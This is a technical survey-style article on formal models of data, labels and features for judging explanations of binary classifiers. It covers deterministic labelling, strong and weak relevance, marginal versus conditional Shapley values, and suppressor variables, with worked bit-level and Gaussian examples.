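# Formal models of data, labels and features for evaluating explanations of binary classifiers

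## Data distribution, labelling rule and feature space

A binary classifier is a function that sorts inputs into two classes, such as scans with and without a tumour. Many classifiers in use today are neural networks, and nobody can tell from their parameters why a given input was put in a given class. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to explain these classifications. Its explanations usually say which parts of the input mattered, such as which pixels in an image. Formal models of data, labels and features describe a classification problem mathematically, and precisely enough to determine whether such an explanation is correct.

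An ordinary dataset of labelled scans cannot show whether an explanation is correct, because it records whether each scan shows a tumour but not which pixels an explanation ought to name. *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (2021) calls this missing information "explanation truth". Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that researchers using real data therefore rely on indirect scores or human judgement, both of which can mislead. An expert may reject a correct explanation because the classifier has picked up a pattern that nobody has yet described. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) cite a review that found more than 400 indirect scores, and they compare the situation to the scoring of clustering algorithms, where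 there is also no outside answer to check against.

One way to evaluate explanations of a binary classifier is to start with a problem whose answer is known by construction. Constructing such a problem requires a probability distribution over inputs, a rule that labels them, and a list of the features that an explanation may name.

### Inputs, labels and the classifier

Statistical learning theory usually starts from a joint distribution, which generates an input X and a label Y together. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), the label in this set-up can remain uncertain even when the input is fully known. The quantity that matters is the probability of the positive label at a given input,

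η(x) = P(Y = +1 given X = x).

Their example is predicting a person's sex from height. At 1.70 metres the probability of "male" might be 0.6, so the best guess is "male", which is wrong 40% of the time. The Bayes-optimal classifier makes the best guess at every x, outputting +1 where η(x) is at least one half and −1 elsewhere. No classifier has a lower error rate. Nobody can compute it on real data, because η is unknown. In a constructed problem, the researcher chooses the distribution and can often write the classifier down, which is a large part of the appeal of such problems.

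A narrower assumption is that the input determines the label. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) defines labels as deterministic if η(x) is 0 or 1 for every x. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, require that some function from inputs to labels has an error rate of zero, which is equivalent for practical purposes. They motivate this condition with medical imaging, where a sufficiently detailed scan, together with relevant patient information, may determine whether an abnormality is present.

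Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, build the assumption into their basic object. A two-class data space is a triple (D, 𝒟, c), where

- D is a set of inputs, each a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and D may be infinite (all images of handwritten digits, say);
- 𝒟 is a probability distribution on D, from which the training and test sets are samples;
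- c is the label map, which gives every x in D its true label c(x), either −1 or +1.

The class imbalance B is the probability of the more common class divided by the probability of the rarer one. It equals 1 when the classes are equally likely and grows as one becomes rarer. A classifier that always outputs the more common class is right with probability B/(B + 1), so high accuracy means little when B is large. B is easy to estimate because it depends only on label frequencies.

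The trained classifier f is a separate function from the true labelling rule c. Its error rate is the probability that f(x) differs from c(x) for an input x drawn from 𝒟. Ben-David and colleagues allow c to be far more complex than any classifier the learner can choose, in which case some error remains even with unlimited data. The rule c covers only the inputs in D, whereas a neural network outputs a class for any array of pixel values, including television static. Many explanation methods alter an input and observe f's output, but the altered input may lie outside D, where there is no true label to compare with.

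Under deterministic labels, the Bayes-optimal classifier is c, with an error rate of zero. This definition excludes many problems, such as predicting death from a critical-care patient's age and pre-existing conditions, or sex from height, because these features do not determine the label. The definition also excludes one of the main examples of Haufe and colleagues, who toss a fair coin for the label, −1 or +1, and then add Gaussian noise to the inputs. Ordinary Gaussian noise is unbounded, so every input could have come from either class. A theorem about two-class data spaces therefore does not cover that example as it stands.

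Mislabelled data is less of an obstacle to using a deterministic c. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, models annotation mistakes as a separate step that corrupts labels after c has assigned them. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf observe that learning depends only on η, whether labels are random because annotators err or because the classes overlap. For judging explanations, the difference seems to matter. If annotators err, each input still has a true label that an explanation can be about, whereas if the classes overlap, an input at which η is 0.6 has only a probability. It may be impossible to tell from the data alone which of the two situations produced it.

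Assuming deterministic labels makes it easier to interpret a failed explanation. If a few selected pixels don't determine the class, the rest of the image must contain the missing information, so the fault lies with the selection. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) keeps the assumption for this reason in a model with many classes, which it reduces to two at a time by labelling class k as +1 and every other class as −1. Wäldchen and colleagues describe both deterministic labels and the limit to two classes as restrictions they hope to relax.

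### A three-bit example

The following two-class data space is small enough to check by hand. Each input has three bits, x1, x2 and x3, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The label is +1 exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | c(x) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | −1 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | −1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | −1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | +1 | 1/4 |

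The positive class has probability 1/4 and the negative class 3/4, so B = 3. The third bit is irrelevant, since changing it never changes the label. A classifier that outputs −1 for everything has an error rate of 1/4. A classifier that outputs +1 exactly when x1 = 1 has the same error rate, because it misclassifies the inputs that begin with 1, 0.

Whether labels are deterministic depends on which features the data includes. If we delete the second bit from every input, an input with x1 = 1 has the label +1 half the time, so the reduced data has no label map even though the world hasn't changed.

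### What counts as a feature

The simplest definition, used by Haufe and colleagues, is that a feature is one coordinate of the input, such as a pixel or a column of a table. Single pixels are rarely of interest, so Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also allow groups of coordinates, such as patches of an image or stretches of a time series. A coordinate identifies a position in the input without specifying its value, so "the first bit matters" is a claim about x1 whether x1 is 0 or 1.

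Wäldchen and colleagues work mostly with partial inputs, which keep the values. They treat an input x as a set of pairs, each made up of a position and its value. A partial input z is any subset of those pairs, and "z ⊆ x" means that x contains z. In the three-bit example, four of the eight inputs contain {x1 = 0}, and two contain {x1 = 1, x2 = 1}. The values matter because {x1 = 0} fixes the label at −1, while {x1 = 1} leaves it open. They measure how far z determines the label by its precision, the probability that a random input containing z has the same class as the input being explained.

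The feature space is the set of features that an explanation may use. It needs limits because if any subset of the input qualifies, an explanation can consist of the whole input, which fixes the label and explains nothing. Typical limits are a maximum size or, for images and text, a requirement that the chosen parts be connected. These limits also determine how much computation a search takes. Wäldchen and colleagues consider a census dataset with 14 columns, where there are 3,432 ways to pick seven, few enough for a computer to try them all. A set of d pixels has 2^d subsets, which for an image of 28 by 28 pixels is a number with 237 digits.

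Most classifiers need a value at every position, so a partial input z must be completed before it can be classified. One method fills the gaps with fixed baseline values. Another draws the missing values from the data distribution and averages over all inputs that contain z. The two methods can give different results. In the three-bit example with f = c, filling the gaps in {x1 = 1} with zeros gives (1, 0, 0), for which f outputs −1, whereas averaging over 𝒟 gives +1 with probability one half. The second method stays within realistic data, but, as Wäldchen (2023) points out in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, the conditional distribution it needs is generally unknown, and nobody knows how to bound the error of a model that approximates it.

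The same paper drops the assumption that features are pieces of the input. Wäldchen replaces them with abstract certificates and records only which certificates apply to which inputs, using a graph with a node for every input and every certificate and a line between the two wherever the certificate applies. For text, a certificate might be the presence of a certain word. In the three-bit example it could be "at least one of the first two bits is 0", which applies to exactly the six negative inputs. No partial input matches exactly six inputs, because fixing some of the three bits always leaves one, two, four or eight. Partial inputs are a special case of certificates, with a line between an input x and a partial input z whenever z ⊆ x.

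Turan and colleagues take an intermediate approach. A pretrained network first translates the image into a list of concepts that people can recognise, and the features are partial inputs of that list. This shortens the list and makes the features easier to read, but it relies on the translation. If the concepts leave out something that the label depends on, the label is no longer a function of the information available to the explanation, as in the earlier example with the missing second bit.

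### Kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each of an input's d coordinates a numerical importance score. Local attributions depend on the input, so each patient gets a separate set of scores, while global attributions describe the classifier as a whole. A common method, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write as a formula, changes one coordinate of the input and takes the difference between the old and new outputs of f.

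An explanation can keep a few coordinates or one partial input and drop the rest, instead of scoring everything. Wäldchen and colleagues define a feature selector as a map that picks, for each input, one feature contained in that input. They use it in a game with two selectors, one meant to help a classifier that sees only the selected feature and the other meant to mislead it.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the ideal counterfactual explanation changes the input as little as possible while obtaining a different output, so it needs a measure of distance. When inputs are bits, the natural distance is the number of bits that differ. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) takes all the closest inputs that give a different output and makes a claim about every one of them. Contrastive explanations need only one input that shows the output can change.

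*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also lists explanations that replace the classifier with a simpler model and explanations that show representative examples from the data.

In the three-bit example, these forms agree on one input and differ on another. Let f equal c again, and take the input (1, 1, 0), which has the label +1. Flipping either of the first two bits changes the output from +1 to −1, a difference of 2, and flipping the third changes nothing, so the attribution is (2, 2, 0). A selector would return {x1 = 1, x2 = 1}, and each nearest counterfactual changes one of the first two bits. All three forms identify the same two coordinates. Now take (0, 0, 1). No single flip changes the output, so the attribution is (0, 0, 0). However, the partial input {x1 = 0} is enough to determine the label, as is {x2 = 0}, and the nearest counterfactual changes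 both of these bits. These are correct answers to different questions, so a claim that a method finds "the important features" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the question.

### Independence and entropy

Two quantities are independent if learning one never changes the probabilities of the other. In the example, the label is independent of x3 because its probability of being +1 is 1/4 whether x3 is 0 or 1. The label depends on x1, since that probability is 1/2 when x1 = 1 and 0 when x1 = 0.

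Two variables are conditionally independent given another variable if they are independent once its value is known. For example, if a fourth bit always copies x1, it depends on the label as strongly as x1 does, but it is conditionally independent of the label given x1 because it adds no information once x1 is known. Conditioning can also create dependence. The bits x1 and x2 are independent across all inputs, but among the negative inputs, x1 = 1 guarantees that x2 = 0.

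Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. For a label that is positive with probability p it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

measured in bits. It is 0 when the label is certain and 1 when the label is a fair coin toss. With p = 1/4 it comes to about 0.81 bits. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after an observation. Seeing x1 leaves no uncertainty half the time (x1 = 0) and a full bit the other half (x1 = 1), so the average is 0.5 bits and the first bit is worth about 0.31 bits of information about the label. The average hides the fact that one particular observation can make matters worse: someone who sees x1 = 1 is more uncertain than before, at 1 bit against 0.81. Seeing the whole input always brings the entropy to zero under deterministic labels. At a height of 1.70 metres, with η at 0.6, about 0.97 bits would remain.

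The third bit is irrelevant by all these standards. It is independent of the label, both on its own and given the other bits, and observing it leaves the entropy at 0.81 bits. In other data, a coordinate can be independent of the label and still improve prediction by helping to remove noise from another coordinate. Statisticians call such a coordinate a suppressor variable.

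## Explaining the labels and explaining the classifier

A high score for coordinate j may mean that the true label c(x) depends on x_j, or that the classifier's output f(x) does. Whether the label depends on x_j can also vary with which other coordinates are already known. Evaluators must choose which dependence a score should reflect before they can judge whether the score is right.

### Three targets for an attribution

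The targets are easiest to compare as yes-or-no conditions on coordinate j:

- Association alone: for some value of x_j, learning that value changes the probability of the label +1 for someone who knows nothing else about the input.
- Association given the rest: learning x_j can change that probability for someone who already knows every other coordinate.
- Influence on f: there are two inputs that differ only in coordinate j and for which f gives different outputs.

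Both kinds of association are properties of the two-class data space, so retraining the classifier doesn't affect them. Influence is a property of f, so relabelling the data without retraining f doesn't change it. Influence also covers every input f accepts, including inputs outside D.

### Strong and weak relevance

The two kinds of association come from research on feature selection, the task of choosing which columns of a dataset to give a learning algorithm. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) compares four definitions of a relevant feature, where a feature is a coordinate. One definition is association alone and another is association given the rest. All four give odd results on an example with five bits, in which x4 is always the opposite of x2, x5 is always the opposite of x3, and the eight possible inputs are equally likely. The label is +1 exactly when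 x1 and x2 differ.

In this example, no bit is associated with the label on its own. Given all the other bits, only x1 is, because x2 and x4 determine each other. Yet a classifier given neither x2 nor x4 can do no better than chance.

Kohavi and John's solution is to use two degrees of relevance, which John, Kohavi and Pfleger had already proposed in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (1994). A coordinate is strongly relevant if the label depends on it given all the others. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but the label depends on it given some subset of the others. Any remaining coordinate is irrelevant. In the five-bit example, x1 is strongly relevant, x2 and x4 are weakly relevant, and x3 and x5 are irrelevant.

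Strong relevance is therefore the same as association given the rest. Association alone is dependence given the empty subset, so it makes a coordinate relevant, but only weakly if other coordinates repeat its information. In the five-bit example, x2 and x4 are relevant but have neither kind of association, so checking each coordinate alone and then given all the others can miss relevant coordinates.

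Kohavi and John also explain strong relevance through the Bayes-optimal classifier, which performs worse without a strongly relevant coordinate. If performance means the error rate, this agrees with the probability definition when labels are deterministic, but may not when they are random. Suppose a coordinate moves the probability of +1 between 0.6 and 0.9. The label depends on the coordinate, but the best guess is +1 either way, so removing the coordinate doesn't change the error rate.

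A different difficulty is that redundancy can leave no coordinate strongly relevant. A Markov boundary is a minimal set of coordinates that carries all the information the input has about the label. *Random Subspace with Trees for Feature Selection Under Memory Constraints* (2017) notes that if every combination of values has positive probability, there is exactly one Markov boundary, and it consists of the strongly relevant coordinates. With redundant data there may be several, and *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) explains that the strongly relevant coordinates are the ones common to all of them. The boundaries may have no coordinate in common. In an example from Kohavi and John, a colour with four possible values is entered into a neural network as four bits, exactly one of which is 1. Any three of the bits determine the fourth, so no bit is strongly relevant, however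 much the label depends on colour.

### Copies, exclusive-or and an ignored coordinate

Three small cases are enough to show that the targets disagree.

In the first example, x1 is a fair coin toss, x2 is a copy of x1, and the label is +1 when both are 1. The classifier f outputs +1 exactly when x1 = 1, so it makes no errors even though it does not use x2.

The second case is exclusive-or (XOR). The bits x1 and x2 are independent fair coin tosses, the label is +1 when they differ, and f equals c.

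The last case is the three-bit example from the previous section, where the label is +1 exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1. This time f outputs +1 whenever x1 = 1 and ignores x2.

| Case | Coordinate | Associated alone | Associated given the rest | Influences f | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, f reads x1 | x1 | yes | no | yes | weak |
| Copies, f reads x1 | x2 | yes | no | no | weak |
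| XOR, f = c | x1 and x2 | no | yes | yes | strong |
| Three bits, f reads x1 | x1 | yes | yes | yes | strong |
| Three bits, f reads x1 | x2 | yes | yes | no | strong |

No two of the targets agree in every row. In the copies case, each copy gives one full bit of information about the label by itself and none once the other is known. Under XOR, each coordinate gives no information by itself and one full bit once the other is known. An explanation of the labels in the copies case could reasonably name either copy or both. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (2020) treats these choices as separate problems. The minimal-optimal problem is to find one set with no redundant coordinates, and the all-relevant problem is to find every relevant coordinate.

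In the three-bit case, an evaluator who judges attributions against the labels would expect x1 and x2 to score highly. The evaluator would reject an attribution that credited only x1, although it describes f perfectly.

A classifier may be more accurate if it ignores a relevant coordinate. Kohavi and John take three independent fair bits and a label that is positive when x1 and x2 are both 1 or x3 is 1. If the learner may only use a conjunction, such as "x1 and x3", its best choice is x3 alone, which is right 87.5% of the time. Adding either of the other bits lowers the accuracy, even though both are strongly relevant. They also describe a coordinate that always equals 1 and is therefore irrelevant to the label. It can still influence f if f compares a weighted sum of its inputs with zero, because the coordinate's weight acts as an adjustable threshold.

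### The Shapley value

Researchers have argued about these targets mostly in connection with the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. In an attribution the players are the d coordinates of the input x. A value function v assigns to every set S of coordinates the output we should expect when only the coordinates in S are known. The Shapley value of coordinate j is

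φ_j = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain j. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when j joins S. The first is the probability that S is exactly the set of coordinates ahead of j if they join in random order. With two coordinates the formula reduces to

φ_1 = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ].

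The scores sum to f(x) minus the average output. This is additive completeness, one of the axioms that together single out the Shapley value.

Those axioms apply to any v, and they leave open what f should do about the coordinates outside S. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare the two main answers:

- the conditional value function, v(S) = E[ f(X) given X_S = x_S ], which averages over inputs that contain the known values;
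- the marginal value function, v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], which draws the missing coordinates from their ordinary joint distribution and takes no account of the known values.

Chen and colleagues call these "observational" and "interventional". For the copies at the input (1, 1), where f outputs +1 and its average output is 0, they give:

| Known coordinates | Conditional v | Marginal v |
|---|---|---|
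| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional value function, φ_1 = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, and φ_2 is also ½. Under the marginal value function, φ_1 = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and φ_2 = 0. The difference comes entirely from the row where only x2 is known. If x2 = 1 then x1 = 1, so the conditional average is +1. The marginal average is 0 because it draws x1 independently of x2, and half the time it evaluates f at (0, 1), an input that never occurs.

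The two value functions agree in the other two cases, because they always give the same result when the coordinates are independent. For XOR at (0, 1), each coordinate scores ½. For the three-bit case at (1, 1, 0), the scores are (1, 0, 0). Neither value function therefore reflects the label's dependence on x2 when f does not depend on x2. The dispute is over how to explain f, and only one of the two can also explain the labels, under a condition described below.

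### The case for the marginal value function

The example with copies comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which uses outputs of 0 and 1, so the scores there are half as large. Janzing and colleagues consider it plainly wrong to credit x2 when f(x1, x2) = x1, because an attribution should give zero to any coordinate that f does not depend on. Conditional Shapley values break this rule, although they satisfy an axiom that seems to require the same thing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom applies to v, and the conditional value function v depends on whether x2 is known even when f does not depend on x2.

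Their argument for the marginal value function is causal. They separate the real properties of an object, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, from the numbers that someone enters into the program. The real properties may cause each other in complicated ways, but the entered numbers cause only the output, and anyone can change one of them without altering the rest. The marginal value function is the expected output after setting the coordinates in S by hand, so the argument requires no causal knowledge about the outside world.

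The creators of SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, justified it by conditional expectations but approximated these with marginal expectations, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should use marginal expectations anyway, and that researchers who tried to improve it with better conditional estimates were therefore making it worse.

Chen and colleagues reproduced the problem with health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The marginal score for body mass index was zero, but its conditional score was not, because body mass index correlates with the columns the model uses. Including it in the explanation also lowered the relative importance of the other columns. The conditional scores of a fixed model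 therefore depend on which unused columns the explanation includes.

They recommend marginal values for cases such as a refused loan, where the applicant wants to know about the bank's particular model. Using loan data and a logistic regression, they reset each applicant's features to the average one by one, in order of their Shapley values. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost inevitable because, in a linear model, the marginal score of feature i is β_i(x_i − μ_i), its weight times its distance from the average, and resetting the feature lowers the log odds by exactly that amount. The experiment shows that marginal values answer the applicant's question about the model, but it doesn't show that every user should ask that question.

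### The case for the conditional value function

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to inputs like (0, 1) in the copies case. The marginal value function splices values from different inputs, and when the coordinates are correlated, the result may look nothing like real data. Training does not constrain how f behaves on such inputs. In the paper's example, splicing images of handwritten digits this way produces images that are not digits.

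A second objection is that "f reads x1 but not x2" may describe only how someone wrote the function. A classifier that reads x2 and ignores x1 would give the same output on every input that can occur. Conditional Shapley values are (½, ½) for both classifiers, whereas marginal Shapley values change from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

Frye and colleagues show how marginal scores could hide discrimination. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network gave the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. Its marginal score for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero, while the two networks had similar conditional scores. The zero would badly mislead a person checking for unequal treatment, although a defender of marginal scores can reply that it is accurate, because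 the network has stopped using the sex column and now gets the information from other columns. Conditional scores have a different problem, since they cannot be used to tell whether a network uses sex or a stand-in for it.

Frye and colleagues also built a problem with a known answer. Each of 10,000 points has 20 coordinates, which in 99% of cases are noisy readings of the same hidden bit. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five coordinates are readings of the opposite bit. An outlier detector classified every point correctly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong if the first five coordinates did not get the five highest scores. Marginal Shapley values were wrong a quarter of the time at the lowest noise level and two thirds of the time at the highest, while conditional ones were wrong far less often. Splicing caused the errors by mixing readings of 0 and 1, which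 created new outliers during the calculation. This test has the opposite bias to the loan experiment, because its correct answer comes from the process that generated the data. The result is evidence against marginal values for anyone who wants to know why a point is unusual, but weaker evidence for someone studying how the detector responds to arbitrary inputs.

Conditional scores reflect the labels only if the classifier is good. Suppose f(x) is the true probability of the positive class, η(x). Averaging f over all inputs that contain the known values then gives the probability of the positive class given those values, which doesn't depend on f. If labels are deterministic and f = c, the conditional value function is v(S) = 2P(c = +1 given x_S) − 1. A coordinate can then have a non-zero score only if the label depends on it given some subset of the others, which is how Kohavi and John define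 weak or strong relevance. Frye and colleagues tested this connection on a drug-use survey, with ten yes-or-no features and a random forest that predicted whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest.

Chen and colleagues accept this use too. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and prefer the latter for scientific discovery. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they also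 assign importance to genes that the Lasso dropped. But marginal values did about as well with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. This approach took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the explanation method.

### How recent work states the choice

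Work from 2026 often treats the question as a matter of what studies should report. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that every study should state its value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent. They list marginal and conditional value functions, as well as the fixed baseline values mentioned in the previous section. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), on models that estimate what students know, also finds no single correct way to treat omitted features.

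Software can obscure the choice. One variant of SHAP for decision trees follows both branches wherever a tree splits on an unknown coordinate, and weights them by how much training data went each way. According to *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, the result reflects the conditional distribution as the fitted trees represent it. But Frye and colleagues found that SHAP for trees gave values closer to the marginal ones. This may be because a tree that splits only on x1 has no branch that depends on its copy x2, so x2 scores zero.

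Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two notions of ground truth in their synthetic framework of September 2026. The first is the set of features responsible for the true label in the data-generating process, and the second is the set of features that change the model's output, including any it uses because of a spurious correlation. They adopt the second and calculate it with the before-and-after difference described in the previous section. To meet the objection about unrealistic inputs, they use artificial data that can be altered without leaving artefacts, for example by removing the wings from a drawing of a bird. This works because they control the data, and it doesn't show how to alter a real scan without leaving artefacts.

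Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, take nearly the opposite position. They define attribution as scoring each feature value's influence on the prediction, and count a score as valid only if the data distribution supports it, so a method may not use artificial inputs. This excludes the usual sampling version of SHAP, as well as LIME, which perturbs the input at random and fits a simple model to the outputs. A version of SHAP that retrains the classifier on every subset of features meets the requirement, but requires too much computation to run. Li and Ting accept that the excluded methods describe f across its whole input space, but consider such descriptions of limited practical use.

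Their own method, DFAX, compares how common a coordinate's value is among inputs that f puts in the same class with how common it is among all other inputs. With simple frequencies, both copies score 1 − 0 = 1 at (1, 1), including the one that f does not depend on. Under XOR, each value is equally common in both classes, so both coordinates score ½ − ½ = 0, although f depends on both. DFAX therefore measures association, with f's predictions in place of the labels, and not influence as defined in the table above. Li and Ting note that using the true labels instead makes it an explanation of the data. In the three-bit case at (1, 1, 0), this raises the score of x2 from 0 to 2/3.

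Sometimes the available information determines which kind of explanation is possible. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from data and recorded predictions, and concludes that without access to f, only explanations true to the data are possible. In the copies case, recorded predictions cannot show which copy f uses. *RelShap* (2026) mixes the two approaches when one coordinate is a known function of another. In its example, x1 is a whole number from 1 to 8 and x2 is half of x1, rounded up. The method computes x2 from x1 when x1 is known, but when only x2 is known, it draws x1 from the full range, even though x2 narrows x1 down to two values.

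Haufe and colleagues object to explaining only the model's behaviour. A developer who wants to delete unused columns only needs to know which columns f uses. A physician who wants to rule out features with no biological relevance also needs to know how the features relate to the disease, which cannot be learned by analysing f alone.

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) remove the classifier and define v(S) as the expected label given the coordinates in S. They find that the resulting scores can still mislead, because knowing one coordinate may create an association between another coordinate and the label. Scoring each coordinate alone avoids this but misses interactions such as XOR. They propose calculating what would happen if someone set the other coordinates from outside, which requires a causal diagram. If x1 determines the label and is copied into x2, then at (1, 1) their formula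 gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of ½. If x2 is the original and x1 the copy, the scores swap, although the data are identical.

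## Features that help prediction but are unrelated to the label

Under XOR, a coordinate that carries no information about the label by itself becomes informative once the other coordinate is known. Suppressor variables follow the same pattern, usually because they measure noise. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but equally common at every age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better by comparing each reading with the normal value for the patient's age.

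In the simplest case, the label z is −1 or +1, the first coordinate is x1 = z + η, where η is noise, and the second is x2 = η. A classifier that uses only x2 can do no better than chance, and one that uses only x1 makes mistakes when the noise is large. But x1 − x2 equals z, so a classifier that uses both makes no mistakes.

A suppressor is connected to the label only through a collider, a third variable that both affect. In the simple case, the collider is x1. A confounder, by contrast, influences both the label and another coordinate, so it is associated with the label. Martin and Haufe note that researchers have defined suppressors in partly contradictory ways since the 1940s. Their definition relies on colliders but also covers coordinates that have some other association with the label. Here, a suppressor is always independent of the label.

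### The statistical association property

An attribution method has the statistical association property if it gives coordinate j a non-zero score only when x_j and the label are statistically dependent. This dependence is what the previous section called association alone, so a method with this property must give every suppressor a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues allow for sampling error by counting only statistically significant scores.

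The property doesn't require a high score for a coordinate that the label depends on, so a method that scores every coordinate zero has it. So does a program that tests each column for association with the label and never uses the classifier. Haufe and colleagues therefore describe the property as necessary but not sufficient for the uses they discuss.

### A Gaussian model with one suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out what over a dozen methods do with a suppressor. Their model is

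x1 = z + η1,  x2 = η2,  y = z,

where z is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The noise terms η1 and η2 are Gaussian and independent of z, with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation ρ. (The paper writes c for the correlation, but here c is the label map.) The label y is independent of x2, whatever the value of ρ.

A linear classifier computes a score g(x) = w1x1 + w2x2 and outputs +1 when the score is positive. To find the best weights, set w1 = 1 and w2 = −b for the moment, so that

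g(x) = x1 − b·x2 = z + (η1 − b·η2).

The label contributes z whatever b is, so the best b makes the noise in brackets as small as possible. The variance of this noise is s1² − 2bρs1s2 + b²s2². It is smallest at b = ρs1/s2, where it equals s1²(1 − ρ²). The optimal weights are therefore proportional to (1, −ρs1/s2). Scaled to length one, they are

w1 = α,  w2 = −αρs1/s2,  with α = 1/√(1 + (ρs1/s2)²).

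This linear classifier is also Bayes-optimal, because the noise is Gaussian and has the same covariance in both classes.

In one of the settings that Wilming and colleagues plot, s1² = 0.8, s2² = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, which gives weights of about 0.70 and −0.71. With x1 alone, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.89 and the accuracy is about 87%. With x2 alone, the accuracy is 50%. Subtracting 1.01 times x2 from x1 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.54 and raises the accuracy to about 97%.

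The suppressor has the larger weight here, and the gap can be much wider. With ρ = −0.8, s1² = 1 and s2² = 0.15, its weight is about 0.90, twice that of x1. Wilming and colleagues conclude that keeping only the top-ranked features would not solve the problem. Part of the gap comes from units, since a coordinate with smaller values needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Multiplying each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation always ranks x1 first in this model, but x2 still gets a nonzero score.

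### What common methods assign to the suppressor

The gradient of the classifier's score is the vector of weights, so x2 gets a value of −0.71. Saliency maps rely on gradients, so they also give each feature its weight in any linear classifier.

Pixel flipping deletes a coordinate and measures how much worse the predictions become. Wilming and colleagues represent deletion by setting the coordinate's weight to zero and measure error as the average squared difference between y and g(x). The terms of this error that involve x2 are w2²s2² and 2w1w2ρs1s2. With the optimal weights, these equal α²ρ²s1² and −2α²ρ²s1². Their sum is −α²ρ²s1², so deleting x2 raises the error by α²ρ²s1², or about 0.25.

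Permutation importance shuffles the values of x2 among the inputs. Shuffling preserves their variance, so the first term stays, but it breaks their correlation with the noise in x1, so the second term disappears. The error rises by 2α²ρ²s1², or about 0.51, which is twice the result for pixel flipping. Accuracy falls to about 81%, lower than with x1 alone, because the classifier now subtracts noise that belongs to a different input.

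Researchers also use pixel flipping to grade other explanation methods. They assume that a good explanation names features whose removal reduces accuracy, a standard called faithfulness. An explanation that names x2 passes this test. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot detect when an explanation names features unrelated to the label, because removing those features can also reduce accuracy.

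A partial dependence plot shows the average score when one coordinate is fixed at a given value and the others follow their ordinary distribution. The average of x1 is zero, so the plot for x2 is the line −0.71·x2.

The remaining methods are easier to compare at a single input. At x = (2, 1), the score is g(x) = 0.69. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input, then multiplies each component by the change in that coordinate. For a linear score, this gives w_j(x_j − x′_j). The paper's formula has squared coordinates, which cannot be right when the gradient is constant. The counterfactual is the nearest point where the score reaches zero.

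| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Pixel flipping | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Partial dependence at (2, 1) | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Shapley value, marginal | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Shapley value, conditional | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Change needed to reach the counterfactual | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| Average score given that coordinate alone | 0.95 | 0 |
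| Activation pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

Since the score is already linear, Wilming and colleagues expect LIME's weights to be approximately proportional to w1 and w2.

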